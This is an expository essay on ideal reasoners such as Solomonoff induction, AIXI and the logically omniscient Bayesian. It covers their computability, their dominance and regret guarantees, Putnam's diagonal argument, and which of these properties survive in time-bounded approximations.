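# Ideal reasoners with unlimited computation, and what their bounded approximations preserve

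## Three ideal reasoners and what they assume

In the theory of computation and in epistemology, an ideal reasoner is an exact definition of perfect prediction, choice or belief that ignores how much computation the reasoning would take. Three such definitions have become standard. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, picks actions to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. The logically omniscient Bayesian of philosophy and statistics holds degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and is certain of every logical truth. No computer can run any of them. Theorists use them as benchmarks and prove guarantees about them, and in much of the research they study how far each guarantee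 carries over to a program with limited time and memory.

Defining a reasoner that nobody can run is useful because it states the problem precisely. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, since a machine could search every line of play, but would not make driving a car trivial, because nobody has stated that problem precisely enough for a machine to compute the answer. AIXI is a proposal for such a statement, and it combines a theory of learning with a theory of decision. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal induction (drawing the best conclusions from incomplete observations) combined with optimal decisions.

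### Programs, halting and the grades of computability

A program here is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a machine reads as instructions. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine, with a tape, a reading head and a table of rules, that can carry out any step-by-step calculation a person could do with pencil and paper. He also showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. We can therefore fix one universal machine U and run every program on it. Choosing a different U changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a constant, which is the length of a translator between the two machines.

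No program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose that some program H could. Then a programmer could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. The contrary program loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When it runs on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Running a program that stops will eventually show that it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop later or run forever.

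Because of that asymmetry, some uncomputable quantities are much easier to approximate than others. A quantity is *computable* if a program that always halts can calculate it to any requested precision. It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach it from below, with estimates that never decrease but come with no bound on their error. It is *limit-computable*, or anytime computable, if a program's successive guesses converge to the right value. These guesses may rise and fall, and the program gives no indication of when they are close. A function f is limit-computable if there is a computable φ with φ(x, k) → f(x) as k grows, and lower semicomputable if some such φ never decreases in k.

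A party can illustrate all three grades. If the guest list is final, the number of chairs needed is computable, because the host can count the names. At an open house with no list and no closing time, the final attendance is lower semicomputable. The count of arrivals climbs towards it and never overshoots, but the host can never declare the count complete. The name of the last guest to arrive is limit computable. The host's best guess is always the most recent arrival, and that guess keeps changing until it is right and stays right, but the host can never tell when that has happened.

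Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable. An ordinary machine cannot approximate an ideal that is not limit-computable, so practical research could not work toward one.

### Solomonoff's prior

Feed a universal machine with fair coin flips in place of a written program. The chance that its output begins with a given string x is Solomonoff's prior:

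$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and 2^(−|p|) is the chance of producing p by flipping a coin for each bit. Shorter programs get more weight, so the formula favors simple explanations without ruling out any program that fits the data. The sum includes only minimal programs, which contain no shorter program that already prints x. Otherwise, it would count the same coin flips twice.

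A toy machine with four made-up programs shows the arithmetic. It is not universal, but the sums work in the same way.

| Program | What it prints | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000… | 1/2 |
| 10 | 010101… | 1/4 |
| 110 | 011111… | 1/8 |
| 111 | 01, then nothing more, though it runs forever | 1/8 |

Every program prints a string that begins with 0, so M(0) = 1. Every program except 0 then prints a 1, so M(01) = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. Only the program 10 prints 010, so M(010) = 1/4, and only the program 110 prints 011, so M(011) = 1/8. After 01, the next symbol is therefore 0 with probability M(010)/M(01) = 1/2 and 1 with probability M(011)/M(01) = 1/4.

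The missing quarter belongs to the program 111, which has stopped producing output. Because of such losses, M is a semimeasure, which means the probabilities of a string's one-symbol continuations can sum to less than the probability of the string itself. Under a measure, the two would be equal. Solomonoff normalisation rescales the two predictions to sum to one, giving 2/3 and 1/3.

The toy example also shows in what sense M is computable. To approximate M(x), run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight when its output first reaches x. The total only rises, so M is lower semicomputable. Predictions are ratios, so their estimates can fall as well as rise. Suppose the program 111 takes an hour to print its two symbols. During that hour the estimate of M(01) is 3/8, and the estimated probability of a 0 next is 1/4 divided by 3/8, or 2/3. Once 111 has printed both symbols, the estimate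 of M(01) rises to 1/2 and the prediction drops to 1/2. A universal machine always has more slow programs that have yet to produce their output, and the halting problem prevents us from identifying all the programs that never will. Leike and Hutter therefore classify M's predictions as limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

M can also be described as a mixture, a weighted sum of hypotheses that acts as one predictor, where the hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The two descriptions agree up to a constant factor. M's guarantees as a predictor depend on dominance, which means that for each hypothesis, M gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

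### AIXI

Prediction leaves the sequence alone, while an agent changes what it will see. In each cycle k an agent sends out an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_k. A policy maps each history to an action; an environment maps histories and actions to probabilities of the next percept. AIXI applies the weighting in M to programs q that compute environments, and plans up to a final cycle m:

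$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-|q|}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The innermost sum adds up the weights of all environment programs that would return exactly these percepts in response to these actions. The formula multiplies this sum by the total reward still to come. The sums over percepts then average over what might happen, and each max picks the best action at its future step, given everything seen by then.

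AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. Suppose two cycles remain and two environment programs still fit the history, one of 2 bits and one of 3 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the shorter program has probability 2/3 and the longer has probability 1/3. The action "safe" earns 0.4 under either program, while "try" earns 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer. If only one cycle were left, AIXI would choose "safe", because "try" earns 1/3 on average. With two left, choosing "safe" twice earns 0.8. Choosing "try" first reveals which program is right, so AIXI can pick the better action in the second cycle. That earns 0 and then 0.4 with probability 2/3, or 1 and then another 1 with probability 1/3, an average of about 0.93, so AIXI chooses "try" first.

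AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction, which means it achieves the highest expected reward under its own prior. Hutter's larger claim, that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, needs a separate argument. AIXI is also uncomputable, which Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction. Suppose some computable policy were optimal for AIXI's mixture. Then a computable environment could run a copy of that policy, return reward 0 as long as the agent's actions match the copy, and return reward 1 forever after the first mismatch. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight w in the mixture. An agent that follows the policy sees only zeros, and the future reward it expects eventually falls below w. But this environment still fits everything that has happened, so deviating would give an expected reward of at least w under the agent's own prior. The policy is therefore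 not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

The original infinite-horizon AIXI is not even limit-computable, at least for some choices of universal machine. Leike and Hutter attribute this partly to ties, because increasingly accurate estimates may never confirm that two actions have exactly the same value. The original formula also counts reward only along histories that never end, and environments modelled as semimeasures can end. An ε-optimal agent, which accepts a value within a small fixed ε of the best, avoids the problem of ties. If it also counts the reward from histories that end, it becomes limit-computable.

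### The logically omniscient Bayesian

Solomonoff's prior assigns probabilities to strings of data. The third ideal assigns them to sentences, including the sentences of mathematics. Its degrees of belief, or credences, must be coherent, and Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, spells out the conditions: credence 1 in every logical truth, credence 0 in every logical falsehood, and

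c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B).

If A entails B, the Bayesian's credence in A cannot exceed its credence in B. When evidence E arrives, the Bayesian changes its credence in A to c(A and E)/c(E).

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces this notion of coherence to the logician Haim Gaifman's work of 1964 and shows how much it demands, using the example of a computer whose output is hidden. Someone may be unsure of the output because it depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, which is empirical uncertainty and can be resolved only by looking. They may also be unsure because it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, which is logical uncertainty and can be resolved by thinking alone. Probability theory allows only the first kind. If the digit is in fact a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner who is certain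 of the axioms must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner can hold intermediate credences only about empirical claims and about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

Coherence leaves those remaining credences open, and some ways of assigning them are better than others. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) constructs credences over all the sentences of higher-order logic, a language rich enough for ordinary mathematics. These credences agree with deduction wherever the probabilities are 0 and 1, and they also allow instances of a universal law to confirm it. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that this construction has no computable approximation, so it is not even limit-computable. Coherence alone is limit-computable, since Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm whose successive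 credences converge to coherent ones.

### Three assumptions that come apart

Discussions of these ideals often conflate three assumptions: that the reasoner has unlimited computing steps, that it knows all logical consequences, and that it is not part of the world it models.

"Unlimited steps" can mean an ordinary machine with no deadline. Such a machine prints every theorem sooner or later, but it has not printed them all at any finite time, and it searches forever on a sentence with neither proof nor refutation. Logical omniscience requires a reasoner that has in effect finished infinitely many steps before it answers. Pettigrew's defence of omniscience for ideal agents relies on this stronger reading. If the agent can acquire logical knowledge instantly and without using any resources, then it must acquire all of it, because the statistician I. J. Good proved that information acquired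 without using resources never lowers the expected value of a decision. The same agent may remain ignorant of empirical facts, because gathering evidence still takes resources.

A reasoner needs very little computation to know all the logical facts about a small enough subject. In Pettigrew's example, the reasoner chooses between two hypotheses about a coin's bias after seeing it tossed twenty times. Anyone who understands the set-up can see how the possible results bear on each hypothesis.

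Solomonoff's prior and AIXI assume logical knowledge, even though their definitions don't mention sentences. Bayesian updating requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, so the reasoner must know what each hypothesis implies, as the Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* explains. M adds a program's weight to the probability of x if the program's output begins with x, no matter how long the program takes to print it. M therefore represents uncertainty only about which program is running, not about what each program will do.

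A different kind of assumption is that the reasoner stands outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, so she cannot store even one complete model of it. Her own decision is also one of the facts about that world. AIXI is in Alexei's position, because Hutter defines the agent and environment as two machines with separate work tapes, and neither can read or alter the other's. Leike and Hutter's trick environment shows that AIXI could not be part of its environment, because a computable world cannot contain an uncomputable agent.

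The assumption that a reasoner is outside its environment is separate from the assumption of unlimited computation. A chess program has limited computation and still treats itself as outside the board, while some models with unlimited computation include the reasoner in its world. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, built a version of AIXI called reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like itself. It uses a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it, and that avoids paradox by answering at random when any fixed answer would make itself false. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which puts reflective AIXI in a better position on computability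 than the original. It still assumes unbounded computation, as do the agents that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Those agents start from a Solomonoff prior over whole universes, themselves included, and predict their own actions along with their percepts. Such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because its own choice is evidence about the copy's.

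Dropping the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment can also break proofs. Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct fix, letting the universal prior predict actions and percepts together as a single sequence. They then considered an environment that returns whatever bit the agent just played. For some action sequences, the probability that the joint model assigns to the percepts shrinks towards zero, while the probability under AIXI's own mixture stays above a fixed positive amount. Those sequences are adversarial, and whether the agent's own policy would ever produce one is an open question.

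### A test for what survives

We have to compare an ideal reasoner with a bounded version of it one property at a time. We first check whether the ideal actually has the property, and if it does, whether the proof still works when running time, memory or program length is limited. If the proof fails, a weaker property may hold instead. How useful that weaker property is depends on the class of rivals or hypotheses it is relative to, and on whether it holds at finite times or only in the limit.

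Chess gives a small model of the procedure. A player with unlimited computation never misses a forced win, because it searches the whole game tree. That proof doesn't apply to a player with a time limit, who can't search the whole tree. A program that searches every line nine half-moves deep still never misses a forced mate in five. This guarantee holds after a finite time, but it covers only a narrow class of wins, and the computation required multiplies with every further half-move. A program that keeps deepening its search with no deadline will eventually find every forced win, but that doesn't help a player with limited time.

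## Dominance in Solomonoff induction and why no computable predictor has it

Solomonoff's prior M gets its guarantees as a predictor from dominance, which is easy to prove for any mixture. Take a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, and so on, each of which assigns a probability to every finite string x. Give each hypothesis a positive weight w(i), so that the weights sum to at most 1, and add up the weighted probabilities. For every hypothesis i and every string x,

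$$\xi(x)=\sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x)\;\ge\; w(i)\,\mu_i(x).$$

Dominance follows directly because no term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms.

To get a guarantee about prediction from this, we need a way to score predictors. Log loss charges a predictor −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the symbol that then appeared. Certainty in the right symbol costs nothing, a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so a predictor's losses over the string x add up to −log ξ(x). The mixture's regret against hypothesis i, meaning its extra cumulative loss, is therefore

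$$-\log \xi(x)+\log\mu_i(x)=\log\frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;-\log w(i).$$

If a hypothesis has weight 2^(−20), the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million symbols, that averages at most 0.00002 bits per symbol. If the hypothesis always gives the true next symbol probability 1, the mixture can give the true symbol probability 1/2 or less at most 20 times, because each time adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss.

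In the toy machine from the previous section, program 10 has weight 1/4 and prints 010101…. On that sequence, M loses nothing on the first symbol and 1 bit on each of the next two. It loses nothing after that, because no other program still fits. The total loss is 2 bits, which exactly equals the bound of −log₂(1/4).

The bound holds for every string, whatever process produced it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) compares this kind of guarantee to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. Similarly, the regret bound guarantees that if some predictor in the class has a low loss, the mixture's loss is at most a constant higher, though it doesn't guarantee a low loss in every case.

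### Convergence to the true probabilities

We can prove more if a computable measure μ really does generate the data. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that M's predictions then converge to those of μ with probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, state his bound on the total error for binary sequences, where w is the weight of μ in M and E is the average over sequences drawn from μ:

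$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\big[(M(0\mid x_{<n})-\mu(0\mid x_{<n}))^2\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\frac1w.$$

This follows from the regret bound. M's expected regret at each step, measured in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared error at that step. The expected regrets sum to at most ln(1/w), so the squared errors sum to at most half of that.

With w = 2^(−20), the right-hand side is about 6.9. A step on which M's probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 693, even on an infinite sequence. The theorem doesn't limit when these steps occur, so a large error could still come after a billion good predictions.

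"With probability 1" also allows exceptions. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out, such as a check that half the symbols of a fair coin's sequence are zeros. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal version of M and a Martin-Löf random sequence for the fair coin on which M's predictions don't converge to the true probability of 1/2. At a non-vanishing fraction of steps, this M gives the next symbol a probability of at least 2/3. Such exceptions have total probability zero, so they don't contradict Solomonoff's theorem. Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal version of M has them.

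### Putnam's diagonal argument

A mixture of all computable measures would have a constant regret bound against every computable predictor. But people and machines can only use predictors that a program can compute, and no such mixture is one of them. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam wanted Carnap's method to detect every computable pattern eventually and also to be computable itself, and he proved that no method can do both. In the simplified version that Sterkenburg gives, we take any computable predictor p and build a sequence against it:

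1. Compute the probability that p gives to a 1 as the first symbol. If it is at most 1/2, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
2. Show p the symbols written so far, compute the probability that it gives to a 1 next, and choose the next symbol by the same rule.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The predictor p assigns probability at most 1/2 to each symbol in this sequence, so it loses at least n bits on the first n symbols. But the sequence is computable, because p and the rule are both computable, so some program predicts it perfectly and loses nothing. The regret of p against that program grows without limit, whereas dominance would keep it below a constant.

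(There is a small technicality. A program that can only calculate p's probabilities to a requested precision may never recognise an exact tie. It can instead pick a symbol that p rates below 0.51, which costs p almost a full bit each time.)

Laplace's rule of succession shows how simple the losing sequence can be. After n symbols of which k were ones, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability starts at 1/2, so we write 1. It rises to 2/3, so we write 0. It returns to 1/2, and we write 1 again. Continuing this way produces the alternating sequence 101010…, and Laplace's rule never gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability above 1/2.

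A programmer could mix Laplace's rule with a hypothesis that predicts alternation. The mixture would learn this sequence, but it would also be computable, so it would fail on some other sequence. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that the predictor that beats p needs only about as much computing time as p, so the problem also arises among predictors with a time limit.

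### The escape through semimeasures, and its price

Solomonoff noted in his 1964 paper that a mixture of all computable measures is not computable. His other proposals led to M, and Leonid Levin later made them rigorous. Sterkenburg presents Levin's framework as an attempt to escape the diagonal argument by enlarging the class of predictors.

The same idea is easier to see with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, … that return an answer for every input. Then g(i) = f_i(i) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list. So no program can produce that list. If we also admit programs that run forever on some inputs, the contradiction disappears, because g can be on the list as some f_i as long as f_i(i) has no value. A program can list this larger class by listing all program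 texts.

Levin's class contains the lower semicomputable semimeasures, including those that come from programs whose output stops. A program can list them all, and their mixture, which is M up to a constant factor, is also lower semicomputable. M therefore belongs to the class it dominates, whereas Putnam's argument shows that no computable measure dominates all the computable measures.

M's predictions are ratios, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that these ratios are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof, also by diagonalization. Suppose a program could approximate M's predictions from below. We run it on longer and longer strings of ones until it confirms that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. It eventually will, because M's predictions converge on the sequence of all ones. We then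 write a 0, add ones until the program confirms the same thing again, write another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, so M's predictions must converge on it too. But M gives the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 at infinitely many places, which is a contradiction.

M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable, so a guess after a day of computing may be worse than the guess after an hour. To use M, a forecaster has to stop computing at some point and announce a number. Sterkenburg argues that if a program decides when to stop, the announced predictions are computable and Putnam's argument applies to them. If no program can make that decision, nobody can carry out the procedure.

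Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, studied which computability classes have universal mixtures. For predictors, as opposed to the measures behind them, Sterkenburg concludes that no level has a predictor that does nearly as well as every other predictor at that level. This includes the limit-computable predictors, one level up. Given a device that solves the halting problem, Putnam's construction works against them too, and stronger devices extend it to the levels above.

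### A simpler mixture with the same computability

If M's predictions are only limit-computable, the benefit of using semimeasures is unclear. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who gives up computability should not use the mixture of all computable measures instead. That mixture loses no probability, and it assumes that a computable process generates the data, which is more natural than the corresponding assumption for semimeasures.

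M did seem to have the advantage of being limit-computable. In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik defined a mixture D of all computable measures and conjectured that D is not even limit-computable. The difficulty is that no program can tell which programs compute measures, and a mixture that includes programs that don't is no longer a mixture of measures.

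In August 2026 Cole Wyeth proved that, with suitable weights, a mixture of all computable measures is limit-computable. The algorithm, which Wyeth developed with Ebtekar and Hutter, converts every program into a measure, and if a program already computes a measure, the algorithm leaves that measure unchanged. It therefore never decides which programs compute measures.

The conversion treats each output of a program as a constraint that places the probability of some string in an interval. At each stage the algorithm runs the program a little longer, adds any new constraints to its list, and uses a fixed rule to choose a measure that satisfies them all. If a new constraint conflicts with the list, the algorithm ignores it and all later ones. When a program computes a measure, the intervals shrink around its values, and the algorithm's choices converge to that measure. Otherwise the constraints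 eventually conflict or the program stops producing them. The algorithm's choice then stops changing, and the final measure is computable because a finite list of constraints determines it. The mixture is a weighted sum of all these measures, with weights that add up to 1. Every computable measure appears in the sum, so the mixture has a constant regret bound against every computable predictor.

This refutes the conjecture as a general claim about mixtures of all computable measures, but it doesn't settle it for D, because Hutter and Muchnik fixed D's weights in advance. D leaves out every program that fails to compute a measure, so its total weight depends on which programs fail. Wyeth's mixture removes this dependence by giving a failed program's weight to a substitute measure.

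Leike and Hutter designed a universal machine for which a different object with a similar name, the "measure mixture", is not limit-computable. The measure mixture removes from M the contributions of programs that print only a finite string, whereas Wyeth's mixture replaces those programs. For each number n, Leike and Hutter's machine has a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs an endless series of searches, printing another zero after each success. If a search never succeeds, the output stops there. The measure mixture counts the program's weight only if every search succeeds, so if the mixture were limit-computable, there would be a limit-computable way to find out for which n every search succeeds. The searches can be chosen so that this is impossible.

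| Mixture | Contents | Probabilities of strings | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M | All lower semicomputable semimeasures | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| Leike and Hutter's measure mixture | M without the programs whose output ends | Not limit-computable for some universal machines | Not limit-computable for some universal machines |
| Hutter and Muchnik's D | All computable measures, with fixed weights | Conjectured not limit-computable | Conjectured not limit-computable |
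| Wyeth's mixture | All computable measures, with a substitute for each failed program | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |

M still dominates a larger class, and it beats Wyeth's mixture on some infinite sequences. But if the goal is only to predict about as well as any computable predictor, the two offer the same kind of guarantee at the same level of computability, and only Wyeth's is a true probability measure. This weakens the case for treating M as the correct universal prior. Wyeth's mixture may also converge more widely than M. Hutter and Muchnik proved that D converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, and Wyeth expects the same of the new mixture if its weights are chosen to match.

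### Neth's dilemma

There are two familiar objections to using M for actual predictions. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that the standard replies to them are incompatible with each other.

The first objection is that M depends on the choice of universal machine. After ten zeros, M predicts another zero if the machine's language makes "all zeros" a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones", but it can predict a one if the language makes the second program shorter. Neth calls a machine with the second kind of language "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented color "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and which description is simpler depends on which words the language treats as basic.

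Defenders of M reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Any two versions of M dominate each other, because each machine can run the other's programs using a translator, so their predictions converge with probability 1 as the data accumulate. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, but it helps little in the short run. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, one version of M may lose about 1,000 bits more than the other, which is as much as random guessing loses over 1,000 binary symbols.

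The second objection is that nobody can compute M. The usual reply is that we can compute approximations, for example by stopping every program after a fixed number of steps. Neth treats any such approximation as a computable probability measure. By Putnam's argument, this measure gives probability zero to at least one computable infinite sequence.

If two approximations use different universal machines or different ways of cutting off the computation, one may give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. In that case they no longer dominate each other, and the theorem behind the first reply doesn't apply. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which the two priors, updated on the same data, move towards maximal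 disagreement.

Defenders can therefore appeal to convergence or to computable approximation, but not to both. Accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences might avoid this dilemma. But those approximations would all rule out some computable sequences before seeing any data, and M was supposed to make no assumption beyond computability.

Neth also considers a defender who says that M represents their real probabilities and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. This would avoid the problem if anyone could hold an uncomputable prior, but Neth finds it plausible that a physical agent can only represent and act on a computable one.

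The argument shows that approximations are not guaranteed to converge, but it doesn't show that they usually diverge. If two computable mixtures both give positive weight to a measure μ, and μ generates the data, then both converge to μ with probability 1, and so to each other. Bounded predictors can therefore still be guaranteed to agree, but only on data from hypotheses they share, and someone has to choose those hypotheses.

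### A prior relative to the reasoner's information

Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate M gives almost no guidance. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction, which suggests that better methods come closer to it. But for any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within a given time limit, so that the predictor counts as an approximation of M on that machine. Every approximation also loses universal reliability, which was M's distinctive merit.

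Sterkenburg also doubts that M's preference for short programs explains its success. The proof of dominance uses only the fact that every hypothesis has positive weight, and other computable weightings give the same kind of guarantee. Sterkenburg thinks designers of learning methods would do better to examine the assumptions behind their methods, since every computable method has some.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity is relative to a language, and they propose replacing it with accessibility, which is how easily a reasoner can reach a hypothesis from the information it already has. Their example is a function on the numbers 0 to 18 with three known values: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The rule f(x) = x fits these values and gives f(0) = 0. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also fits but gives f(0) = 9. About 288 quintillion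 functions fit the three values, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for f(0), so the data alone favor neither. But anyone can write a predictor that settles on the first rule after seeing one value. To pick out the second rule before seeing all three values, a predictor would need the equivalent of those values built into its code.

To make this precise, they give the universal machine an extra read-only tape q, which holds everything the reasoner can look up. It might contain programming languages, stored files or a copy of the web. M^q(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its program is random and it can read q. For a rival predictor with program p, they define the information that p has about x beyond what is in q as

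$$I^q(p:x)=\log\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

where M^{p,q} can read both p and q. This is the number of bits that M^q would save on x if it could also read p. Their theorem states that the regret of M^q against the rival is at most I^q(p:x), plus a constant that depends only on the universal machine. To beat M^q by a wide margin, a rival's code must contain information about the data that the reasoner didn't have. They also prove that no short program can create such information.

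Suppose a specialised rival's code is 10 million bits long. A bound based on code length would only limit M's regret to about 10 million bits. If the code is in a file that a 200-bit instruction can fetch from q, the regret of M^q is at most about 200 bits plus the constant. Irrelevant code also adds little to the theorem's bound. A rival that carries an endless supply of random bits has infinitely long code, but those bits contain almost no information about the data.

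This is a good answer to the worry about the choice of machine. A reasoner whose tape holds interpreters for both an ordinary language and one that treats "grue" as a basic term will do nearly as well as someone who started with either. The arrangement of the tape still matters, since a file with a shorter address gets more weight. An address in a store of 10^15 bits takes about 50 bits, or about 100 with a marker for where it ends, so a bad arrangement adds at most about 100 bits to the total loss over the whole sequence, plus the constant. That is negligible for a long text, but it is enough to leave the choice between green and grue open for someone who has seen thirty emeralds.

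Defenders of this reply also avoid part of Neth's dilemma. They accept that reasoners with different information should start from different priors, so they don't need long-run convergence to justify the choice of machine. But the prior is then no longer universal in the sense of being the same for everyone.

It does much less about uncomputability, since M^q is as uncomputable as M. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that every computable predictor can suffer infinite regret against another computable predictor, and they leave the trade-off between computing time and learning from little data outside their paper's scope.

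That omission matters because their measure of accessibility ignores computation time. Suppose the tape contains a 2,000-bit number that is the product of two large primes, and the data depend on those primes. A short program can find them by trying every possible divisor, so by this measure a rival given the primes has almost no extra information, and M^q will do about as well as that rival. A real predictor that had to find the primes by trial division would need far longer than the age of the universe, and would lose to the rival on every symbol that depends on them. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that general-purpose AI systems aim to approach the theorem's regret bound only against rivals that need far less computation than the system has.

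## Prediction under a time limit

The obvious way to make Solomonoff's mixture computable is to keep only the programs of at most l bits and give each of them t steps to make a prediction. If a program runs out of time, we count its prediction as 1/2. Every program then has a prediction within t steps, so the halting problem no longer matters.

The proof of dominance needs no change, because it works for any mixture. Suppose the list holds 1,000 predictors with equal weights, and each takes a millisecond per prediction. The mixture's regret against any of them is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, on a sequence of any length. But the mixture has to run all 1,000 predictors to make one prediction, so each prediction takes a second.

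There are about 2^(l+1) programs of at most l bits, so one prediction takes on the order of t·2^l steps. For l = 20, that is about two million programs. For l = 100, enough for about twelve characters of text, one prediction would take about six million times the age of the universe at a microsecond per program.

A class this small may also contain nothing useful. In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Manfred (2015) imagines running a truncated Solomonoff predictor on fifty years of stock prices with today's largest supercomputer. The predictor runs out of time before it finds a useful program that reproduces the prices exactly, because such programs are so rare. A program that gets most of the data right can be made exact by adding a list of corrections, but the list is long. In a million bits of data, recording the position of one error takes about 20 bits, so a model with 1,000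 errors needs about 20,000 extra bits. Predictors that output probabilities need no such list, because a surprising symbol lowers their weight without eliminating them.

### The diagonal argument with a clock

The mixture takes about 2^l times as long as the members of its class, so it lies outside the class it dominates. Better programming can't bring it inside, because Putnam's argument also applies under a time limit. For any predictor p that needs at most T steps per prediction, a program can print Putnam's losing sequence for p by running p once for each symbol and then comparing two numbers. This program takes only a few more than T steps per symbol and is longer than p by a fixed number of bits.

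The mixture of 1,000 predictors takes a second per prediction, so it fails on some sequence that takes slightly more than a second per symbol to generate. A new mixture of 1,000 predictors that each take about a second would need 17 minutes per prediction, and it would fail on a sequence that takes slightly longer than that per symbol. The next mixture would need 12 days per prediction, and the one after that 32 years.

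*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses the same construction to prove that a predictor must be at least about n bits long to eventually learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. Legg notes that the proof also works for complexity measures that count time or memory, because reversing a predicted bit takes almost none of either.

If the time limit applies to the sequences but not to the predictor, a short predictor can learn all of them. Legg describes one that sees n symbols, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, and copies the next symbol from the first program whose output matches what it has seen. It eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence whose first n symbols can be printed by some program in fewer than 2^n steps. But after 50 symbols, it needs about 5 × 10^30 steps per prediction.

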